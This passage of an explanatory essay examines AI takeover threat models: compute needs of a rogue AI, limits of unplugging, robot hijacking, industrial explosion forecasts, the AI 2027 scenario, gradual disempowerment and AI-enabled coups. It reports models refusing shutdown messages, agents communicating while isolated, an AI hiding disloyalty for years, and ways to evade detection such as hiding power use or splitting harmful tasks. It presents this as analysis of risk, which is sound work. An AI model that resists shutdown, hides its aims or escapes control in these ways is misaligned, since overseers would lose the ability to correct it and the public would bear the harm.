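Others think chips are scarcer than researchers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the scaling of compute "the key to AI progress", though it says new algorithms and data matter too. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million new researchers with no extra chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

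Good judgement about experiments can partly make up for a shortage of chips. A project might spend 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project would still take 40.6% of the original time, so it would go only about 2.5 times as fast. If AI also chose experiments well enough to cut chip time by a factor of 2.3, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, the project would take 18% of the original time and go about 5.6 times as fast.

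Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The probability that better judgement alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. Their tasks each used a single chip, and the forecast assumes that judgement improves just as fast in research that uses many thousands.

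Evidence from inside companies doesn't settle the dispute, because ideas and compute have grown together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the researchers had gained both better coding agents and more chips. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions another possible limit, the need to collect data from real-world experiments, which a faster computer can't speed up.

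The answer also affects how useful an off switch would be. If progress depends mainly on compute, an AI that wanted to improve itself without permission would need many chips, and people would have a good chance of noticing. If it depends mainly on ideas, far fewer chips might be enough.

### Why not just unplug it?

An AI needs chips and electricity to run, and people currently control both. A model can refuse a message telling it to stop, as some did in *SysAdmin*, but people don't need its cooperation to cut the power.

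The largest AI systems are also hard to hide. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which meter its use for billing. So if a developer lost control of its own software, the cloud company could still turn off the machines running it.

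Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much electricity a rogue AI population would need. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and 1.74 million H100 equivalents work out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. If each H100 equivalent ran 15 digital workers, each worker would need about 75 watts. A million workers would need 75 megawatts, as much as 59,000 homes, and an electricity company would know about a customer of that size.

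However, this protection is weaker than it looks. Estimates of the number of workers per chip vary so much that a million workers might need anywhere from 1.7 megawatts to 1.3 gigawatts, and many ordinary businesses use at least as much as the low figure. Efficiency gains would also reduce the power needed over time. If the same chips can run three times as many workers each year, a workforce that needs 75 megawatts today would need 25 after one year and about 8 after two. An unusual electricity bill also shows only that someone is using a lot of power, not whether the chips are working for their owner.

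Chip use is also not limited to a few companies. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than a third of the worldwide total of 20 million. Epoch AI suggests that smaller AI companies and users of freely available models probably account for much of the rest. Turning off a developer's computers would not stop a copy of its model that was already running somewhere else.

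Even a model that has never escaped may run in several places. SpaceX, for example, rents out part of its data centres to customers including Anthropic and Google. Completely shutting down a widely used model could therefore require competing companies to cooperate quickly, and possibly countries as well.

It is unclear whether today's models could keep copies of themselves running without help, because the two studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed conflict. A copy would need to find suitable chips and keep access to them, and ordinary security might well catch it, as Alibaba's firewall caught ROME. But we can't learn from firewalls how many cases they have missed.

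In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that being able to unplug a hostile AI would make things harder for it, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. If people build huge numbers of AIs and use them throughout the economy, the AIs could behave well for years and act only when they had a good chance of winning. By then they might have human allies, or computers that their owners wrongly believed were under control. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them.

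Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because it would leave a lot of computing power available to any single AI that got loose. This is a fair point about chips that anyone can rent, but it is less convincing as an argument against caution in general. A world with few capable AIs would also have fewer that could get loose, and fewer businesses that couldn't manage without them.

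Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative. They require the AIs to share a hostile aim, hide it from everyone who tests them and time their move correctly. Present systems often fail at much easier tasks. The argument is better as a warning about future AI that is at least as capable as people and already present everywhere than as a description of what a current model could do with stolen chips.

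### Noticing in time, and being willing to act

People won't use an off switch until they realise that they need to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been communicating while they were supposed to be isolated. If an AI quietly does damage while continuing its normal work, its operators may have no reason to look. They may also struggle to tell a dangerous AI from a software fault or a human hacker, as the ROME team did at first.

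Even a clear warning may not be enough, because turning off an AI that people depend on is expensive. OpenAI's products alone serve around a billion users. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $1 billion, and ignoring a real danger would do $1 trillion of damage to the world. For society as a whole, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.1%. But if only $20 billion of the damage would fall on the company, the shutdown is in its own interest only if the chance is above 5%. At a 2% chance, the company would save money by leaving the AI on, but the world would face an expected loss of $20 billion.

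Laws can narrow this gap by making developers pay for more of the harm, or by giving someone else the power to order a shutdown. Having the option of a partial shutdown also helps. An operator that can isolate one data centre, or go back to an older model for a few days, loses much less from a false alarm, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Shutting AI off will probably become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on it. An off switch that would cause little disruption today could eventually cause so much that nobody dares to use it, even if no AI ever resists.

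## Could an AI take over factories and robots?

An AI that gained control of every robot in the world today could not run industry with them, because people still do most of the work that keeps factories, power stations and data centres going. That could change if people automate this work. Some researchers think robots could then multiply very quickly, which would remove one of the main practical obstacles to an AI takeover.

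### The robots that exist

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025 and installed more than 600,000 during the year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The total grew by 9%, and at that rate it would double about every eight years. Most of these robots are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble things.

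Human workers still greatly outnumber robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that manufacturers have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea, which has the highest density, has about one for every nine. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

Humanoid robots look most like the machines in films, but there are far fewer of them. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected nearly 60,000 for the whole year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives higher counts for the same six months: more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over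 30,000 for Chinese companies alone from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts the figure at over 40,000. The counts may differ partly because of how a humanoid is defined, since some manufacturers make versions on wheels.

Most industrial robots repeat movements that a person has programmed. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. Engineers therefore had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. A welding arm can work all night, but it can't fetch its own parts, repair itself or switch to making something else.

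AI is making robots more versatile. Some can now fold laundry or assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. More than 70% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to industrial and commercial users, up from about 50% a year earlier.

It is less clear how much useful work humanoids do there. The report that Tao and Zhang cite describes routine, large-scale use, but it comes from an industry body that has an interest in promoting them. Smart Analytics Global still sees problems with humanoids' reliability, safety, cost and accuracy in handling objects. It doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

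### Could an AI commandeer them?

An attacker may be able to take over a networked robot as they would any other computer. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND consider what this could mean if robots become common and there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If many robots shared the same security flaw, a hostile government or a rogue AI might gain control of them all at once. The researchers warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an enemy.

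The danger depends on what the robot can do. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could cause much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about future robots that move easily, handle objects well and have enough computing power to run an advanced AI on board. A robot without that computing power is less useful to an attacking AI, and if it takes its orders over a network, people can cut the connection.

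Few of today's robots have all three features. Most industrial arms stay in one place and do one job. Humanoids are more versatile, and two companies, Agibot and Unitree, ship about three-quarters of them. A flaw in one company's software could therefore affect a large share of humanoids, but the two companies together account for only about 45,000 of 60,000 machines.

Manufacturers can also make hijacking harder. Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, blocking wireless signals from anyone but authorised controllers, and giving every robot a way to shut down safely. They also recommend leaving out any ability that a robot doesn't need for its job. But limiting the harm a robot can do usually limits its usefulness too.

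Causing damage with hijacked robots is much easier than running industry with them. An attacker may need only a few minutes of control to stop a production line, but to keep it working, an AI would need months of control, along with electricity, spare parts and raw materials, while the owners tried to get their factory back. Large-scale sabotage could be catastrophic, but it would not give the AI a working economy.

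RAND has also designed a crisis exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The exercise starts with the AI already in control, so it is not evidence that an AI could gain that control.

### The people an AI depends on

An AI needs a great deal of human labour to stay switched on. Technicians replace faulty chips and repair cooling systems in data centres. Other workers bring fuel to power stations and mend power lines after storms. Making new chips requires specialised factories, which need pure chemicals, precise machines and people who can fix them. All of this depends on mines, refineries, lorries and ports. Software can plan much of this work, but it needs people or robots to carry it out.

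The parts of this system would fail at different speeds. If 5% of an AI's chips broke each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. But if the power station stopped, all of them would stop as soon as any backup supply ran out. An AI that had automated every data centre would therefore still depend on whoever supplied its electricity.

A RAND team examined this problem in a 2025 study of whether AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. The study did not address whether an AI would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, lists four requirements in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems needed to cause it, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would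 fail if any requirement were missing.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet with present technology. In the study's disease scenario, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working too, unless it already had robots to replace them.

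However, the study is about extinction, and an AI could rule people without killing them. It could force them to work for it, as the computer does in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Such an AI would not need robots, but its power would be fragile until robots could replace its workers, because people who can keep a power station running can also shut it down.

### How robots could build more robots

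Factories already use robots to make things, including parts for other robots. If robots could do all the work of making robots, from mining the metal to assembling the machine, they could build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers. This could lead to very fast growth, which researchers call an industrial explosion.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. People could wear cameras and microphones while an AI watched them work, advised each one and coordinated large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start early.

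Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch to manual work |

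Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down to 10. The estimate is probably too high. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, in which case the calculation counts the same gain twice. They may also have better machines, which advice from an AI can't supply. Twice as many builders would also need twice as many bricks to build twice as many houses. If each factor were 1.5, output would be only 3.4 times as high.

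In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, until the network could reproduce itself, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

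One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of its buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could reduce this to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average person could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But five months is too short to build the new factories that such growth would need, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would lower the cost of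 construction.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses this as a guide to how fast robots might eventually double their numbers. This is very speculative, because the fast reproduction of insects is not evidence that anyone could design a machine that reproduces as quickly and can also do industrial work such as building power stations.

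### Binder's calculation

Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, uses much more detailed data to study how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining needed to make it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s. Binder uses the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, together with figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

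A toy economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Each product requires some of both:

| To make one unit of | Steel needed | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Machines | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of steel and 100 machines, and each year's production uses up its inputs. Making 200 units of each would take (0.1 × 200) + (0.4 × 200) = 100 units of steel, and the same calculation gives 100 machines. The economy has exactly enough, so it can double in a year and double again the next. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum growth rate for any number of industries.

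Binder found that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Doubling would still take well under two years after accounting for the time it takes to build things. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the economy's output.

Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one could because it needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. Building more factories is pointless without people to staff them, so we consume about four-fifths of what we produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. An automated economy could put far more of its output into growth. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half.

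### Why the first doublings take longer

The yearly figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of machines, and ours does not. If the toy economy started with 100 units of steel but only 20 machines, it would use all its machines, leave 80 units of steel idle, and make only 40 units of each the next year.

The real economy has plenty of factories for consumer goods but few capable robots, and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, total production took several years to double, while electricity generation doubled in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because investors outbid everyone else for the machines and workers needed to make robots. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people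 for a while.

A small industry can therefore grow much faster than the economy around it. Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid robot shipments to reach 500,000 by 2030. Shipments would have to double about every 16 months to reach that level from 60,000 in 2026. This wouldn't require an industrial explosion, because manufacturers can buy motors, batteries and labour from the existing economy.

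But small numbers need many doublings to become large ones. Sixty thousand humanoids would have to double 14 times to reach about a billion, since 60,000 × 2¹⁴ is 983 million. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| How fast the number doubles | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|
| Every 6 years, as in the latest doubling of the world's robots that Forethought cites | 84 years |
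| Every 2 years | 28 years |
| Every year | 14 years |
| Every year at first, but twice as fast after every 3 doublings | About 6 years |

The last row uses an assumption from Forethought that robots would get cheaper as more are made, at the same rate as products in general have. Forethought has no trustworthy data on this rate for robots and thinks the number of doublings could be anywhere from one to five. Starting with twice as many humanoids would save only one doubling, so it matters little which count of this year's shipments is right.

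### What could slow it down

One objection is that robots might not become skilful enough. Binder replies that an AI able to do every job that people do remotely could also control a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. The hardware seems good enough too. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later began using them to build structures underwater and perform surgery.

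This shows that machines can do skilled work when they are well controlled, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, so elsewhere it was presumably better to send a worker. Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than mental work, because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect and the real world is full of complications.

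Another objection, from a reader's comment on Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, is that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tools and supplies, not design. Input-output tables answer part of this objection because they record supply chains. But even 402 industries are broad categories, and an industry average can hide a crucial machine that only one company knows how to make. A shortage of that machine could hold up everything that depends on it.

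Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so the economy could keep growing even if mining became much more expensive. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that if people also stopped burning coal and gas to protect the climate, output would double about every two years instead of every year.

Machines might remain unable to do some tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose work had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. If production doubled every year, it could reach that limit within about five years, or sooner if the remaining tasks required rare skills. Binder predicts that engineers will have automated those tasks by then, but this prediction is not a result from the tables.

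Governments could also forbid or delay the whole process. Binder thinks this would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed the robots would become far richer and stronger than those that didn't. The US already restricts some robots. TechRepublic reports that new rules generally prevent companies from importing or selling new models of advanced robots made abroad. American companies can still build their own under these rules, which fits Binder's picture of countries competing to automate. A worldwide limit would be possible but difficult, because rivals would have to cooperate.

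The biggest uncertainty is that nobody has ever seen a fully automated economy. In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, but the American economy of 1950 still ran on human labour. Binder applies the same method to a fully automated economy and assumes an AI that does not yet exist. In August 2026 he described current systems as "not close" to doing all the mental work that people do.

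Binder and Forethought both estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their estimates are not independent, because Forethought credits Binder, along with Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting its method of comparing factories' output with their cost. Forethought also calls its work a rough research note. Together the two studies make a good case that robots could multiply much faster than they do now if AI could do all the work. They are much weaker evidence that the doubling time would be one year rather than three or four.

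### From building robots to seizing them

In both studies, people build the robots because they are profitable or because a rival country is building them. The AI does what the factory owners want, and neither study describes a rebellion.

To take over, the AI would also have to turn against the owners and control enough of the machines to defeat whatever people and other AIs still controlled. Karnofsky's critics argue that if thousands of companies owned the robots, their competing AI systems might restrain one another.

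Fast growth could weaken that protection by concentrating production. A country with a two-year lead over an otherwise equal rival has four times as much industry if output doubles every year, but only twice as much if it doubles every two years. An AI that ran the leading country's factories would then face less opposition than it would if countries were equally powerful. Forethought also notes that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could make a takeover possible sooner. Binder is more concerned about what governments would do with automated armies and with citizens whose work they no longer needed.

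### How AI 2027 fills the gap

In April 2025, a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that describes how an AI might go from building robots for people to using them against people. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Because its training rewards success at tasks much more than honesty, Agent-4 comes to treat the company's rules as an annoying constraint.

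Agent-4 stays in its data centre because it has more to gain there than by escaping. As long as it appears loyal, people give it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor. It plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but it is meant for cases where someone notices suspicious behaviour.

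The US government, afraid of losing a race with China, then uses its superintelligent AI to industrialise as fast as possible. By 2029 a robot economy does nearly all the useful work. People live on a generous basic income, and most accept that they could not win if the AIs turned on them. But AI 2027 describes how trust grows with every week that passes without treachery. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and carries on expanding.

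The story is more coherent than most films about robot uprisings. The AI never has to seize a factory by force, because people build the factories and put it in charge of them. It also waits until robots can do the maintenance, which meets the requirement in the RAND study that is hardest to meet today.

People in the scenario are also wrong to find the quiet weeks so reassuring. A disloyal AI that was waiting for more robots would behave just like a loyal one, so another quiet week should hardly change anyone's opinion. Tests that could tell the two apart would be much more useful than a long record of good behaviour.

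The story is coherent, but that does not make it likely. Like Karnofsky's scenarios, it requires an AI to hide a hostile aim for years. The AI must also pass that aim on to a successor without any rival AI or worried employee stopping it. The agents in reported incidents, such as ROME, have not waited nearly that long before acting. In the scenario's other ending, written as a path to a good outcome, the government combines the leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight.

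The scenario also requires robots to be built very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics usually expect two kinds of delay. Shortages of things such as compute could slow AI progress, while regulation and the time needed to build factories could slow AI's effects on the economy. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, which leaves only two or three years to build the robot economy. In Binder's model, electricity generation alone takes about four years to double. But Binder assumes no new technology, whereas AI 2027 assumes a superintelligence that could invent better ways to build things. The scenario's least tested assumption is perhaps that such an AI could speed up construction that much.

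### What its authors have changed

"AI 2027" never treated 2027 as a firm date. Its writers' median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035 at publication and have since moved both earlier and later.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Co-author Eli Lifland moved his forecast earlier by a similar amount.

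*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened and found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. If that pace held throughout, the takeover would come between about six months and two years later than in the scenario, which places it roughly five years after publication. The update also changed the forecasting model to allow for the training needed before an AI can benefit from a software improvement, which makes a very fast leap in ability less likely. It stresses that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back.

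These revisions concern how soon AI can write software and do research, so they are little help in judging how fast anyone could build robots. That speed affects how dangerous a disloyal AI would be, as well as when it could take over. If building enough robots for a takeover took ten years instead of two or three, the AI would have to hide its aims for much longer, and people would have more time to discover them.

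## Could people lose control without a revolt or robots?

People could also lose control in ways that look nothing like a robot uprising. An AI could get people to do its physical work. People could hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Or a small group could use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Each of these routes drops or changes some of the six claims in the popular scenario:

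| Claim | An AI acts through people | People hand over decisions | A small group seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone gives an AI a very large supply of compute | Kept | Kept, but spread over many systems | Kept |
| 2. The AI acts against its operators | Kept | Dropped | Dropped, because the AI obeys the group |
| 3. It gains more compute and keeps it | Kept | Dropped, because people supply it willingly | Dropped, because the group controls the compute |
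| 4. It takes over production | Dropped at first | Changed: people put it in charge | Changed: it runs production for the group |
| 5. It commands robots or another physical force | Changed: people do the work at first | Dropped | Changed: the group gives the orders |
| 6. People cannot reverse the result | Kept | Kept | Kept, for everyone outside the group |

### Hiring, persuading and deceiving people

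An AI without a body can still send messages and money. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* notes that AI safety campaigners have often warned that an AI could pay people to act for it. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without a bank account.

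The site has more than 11,000 job ads, according to Semafor, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

But people seem to do much less work through this market than its size suggests. Registrations were approaching 600,000 when Built In published *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, or roughly 50 people for every ad. Ars Technica's reporter earned nothing in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 parcel collection job that attracted 30 applicants and still wasn't done. When the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

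The company says on its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that trials such as an AI-managed laundromat help it learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. Many people seem willing to work for an AI, but agents may not yet be good at managing them.

Persuasion might get an AI help that it couldn't buy, but there is little evidence for this. The review by Uuk and colleagues included only two assessments of persuasion and rated it "weakly plausible". In the experiment where feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate, the models only had to get people to accept a wrong answer, which is much easier than getting someone to commit a crime or guard a stolen data centre.

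An AI could make up for poor persuasion by approaching a huge number of people. Suppose it contacted a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help. It would gain 100 helpers, but if one in 1,000 reported it, the police would receive 1,000 reports. The AI could reduce that risk by splitting a harmful project into jobs that each look innocent, so that nobody doing them knows what they are for.

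An AI could plausibly hire or deceive people into doing short, simple tasks. Such helpers would be a much weaker substitute for the large workforce that keeps an AI running, because they could quit, talk to one another or go to the police. An AI that began with human helpers would eventually need robots, or a hold over its workers that money and lies alone might not provide.

### Handing over decisions piece by piece

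People could also give up control without any AI plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people. If AI becomes better or cheaper at nearly everything people do, that dependence shrinks, and so does the pressure to serve people.

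Economic competition is the clearest example of how this could happen. Suppose a company spends $95 for every $100 it earns. Having people approve every decision would add $10 to its costs, turning a $5 profit into a $5 loss. If its rivals do without human approval, the company has to do the same or go out of business, even if its managers would rather keep it. As more companies replace their workers with AI, wages make up less of the economy and most people have less influence over what it produces.

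Governments need people to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices. If most revenue came from AI companies and machines did most of the work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Politicians might still make the formal decisions, but they could come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

Culture could change for a similar reason. In the past, a culture whose ideas made its members unproductive or got them killed tended to lose out to others. That limit would weaken if machines did the work, so ideas that are bad for people could spread further. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, and even keep them company, which would give it great influence over what they want.

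Changes in one area could then speed up changes in the others. Wealthy AI companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, and people in a culture that admired AI would be less likely to object. Each handover of control might seem sensible at the time, and no AI would have to seek power.

*The Veto Variable* argues that people might lose control even without competition. A single AI with a correctly specified goal of improving people's welfare could still treat their power to override it as an obstacle. Its best strategy might then be to leave them with formal authority but no real control. This argument is theoretical, and an AI that counted being in control as part of people's welfare would have a reason to protect their control.

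### Couldn't people vote, own things and regulate?

Many critics doubt that people would lose their influence just because they lost their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Tom Davidson of Forethought makes a more detailed case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He sees no convincing reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. He argues that if AIs do all the work but earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money would also decide which culture to pay for. And if developers had made AI trustworthy, leaders could ask it where events were heading and agree to change course.

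The disempowerment paper's lead author, Jan Kulveit, answers this kind of objection in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. When he says that people could lose their economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state could stop caring about people, they appeal to democracy and culture. When he raises problems with culture, they return to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture could all weaken for the same reason.

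The chance that the economy, the state and culture all fail people together depends on whether the failures share a cause. If each has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three happen together 0.8% of the time. If they all have the same cause, the figure is 20%. Kulveit gives a good reason to expect a shared cause, but we can't infer from it how likely that cause is.

Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power would keep real power. In a comment on Davidson's post, he notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that rulers can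 lose power without a fight.

Property rights have a similar weakness. Someone who loses their savings can start again if they can still earn a wage. If nobody's work were worth anything, people would depend entirely on the state to protect what they owned or to share out tax revenue.

Davidson adds that a slow process would leave time to respond, with help from powerful AI. Kulveit replies that such an AI would probably come from a large company or a government, so it might serve that organisation and not the person asking for help. Davidson also says warnings could fail, because people might prefer AI that flatters them and companies might stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. He still guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe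 or a few people gaining extreme power.

People might also fight back, which would make a quiet loss of control less likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it. He expects people to organise against changes they dislike, and the sharp rise in American opposition to new data centres during 2026 fits that view. Such resistance would be most effective early, while companies still needed workers and governments still needed voters. It might also be violent, as Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself set off a major social conflict.

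The argument for gradual disempowerment is stronger for ordinary citizens than for the people who own the machines or command the government. More would have to happen for those people to lose power too.

### How control can fail while every machine obeys

Chin and colleagues define control as requiring four things. People must be able to choose and revise goals, have a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Everyone involved must also be working towards compatible goals. AI can damage any of these without disobeying anyone.

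Suppose a court can check 100 pieces of evidence a week, and people start using AI to produce 1,000 convincing fakes. The court can no longer reliably reach the right verdicts, so it has lost control of its basic function, even though every AI does exactly what its user asks and none gains any power. An organisation can lose control in a similar way if it dismisses experienced staff because it wrongly expects AI to replace them.

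Losses like these are often reversible, since the court could hire more staff or find a faster way to detect fakes. Chin and colleagues stress that losing control of one part of a system doesn't necessarily mean losing control of the whole. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. A society might likewise cope with several failing institutions but not with one more.

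Sienicki and Sienicki's test for whether delegation has become permanent disempowerment is whether people can still realistically take back control. They may be able to if they keep the right to make the final decision, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that regularly practises working without its AI can take back control. If it stops training staff to work without it, the hospital may still have the legal right to switch the AI off but be unable to do so safely.

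### Taking power with obedient AI

Some people might use AI to take power deliberately. Someone who wants to seize a country has usually needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, because AI that could do these people's jobs would make most of them unnecessary.

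Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of giving it away. The plot would stay secret only about 13% of the time. If AI reduced the number of people needed to five, it would stay secret about 90% of the time. Real plotters choose people they trust, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how much the need for many helpers protects against plots.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to one leader. Someone with access to an AI's training could give it a secret loyalty, which might persist in the successors it helped build. A small group could also have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Robots would make a military coup easier, but plotters might not need them at first if they could use AI to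 take over existing institutions.

The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup requires, and current systems are far from able to replace an army. Rivals with comparable AI could also resist. But such a coup doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, which is one of the most disputed assumptions in the popular scenario.

A government could also stop listening to its citizens without a coup. Binder, who modelled the growth of a fully automated economy, argues that governments have long been accountable partly because they needed people as taxpayers and soldiers. Engines replaced horses on farms and in the cavalry, and machines could make citizens similarly unnecessary to the state. Strikes and refusals to fight would then lose most of their force.

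Binder compares this with countries whose rulers live off oil and often ignore their people. These countries show that rulers can do without broad public support, but not that they always will. Norway was a democracy before it became rich from oil and has remained one, although it still needs workers and soldiers. Binder doesn't think the outcome is inevitable either. The machines that build drones could also build houses and hospitals, and he thinks they could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade of full automation.

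### Why obedience may not be enough

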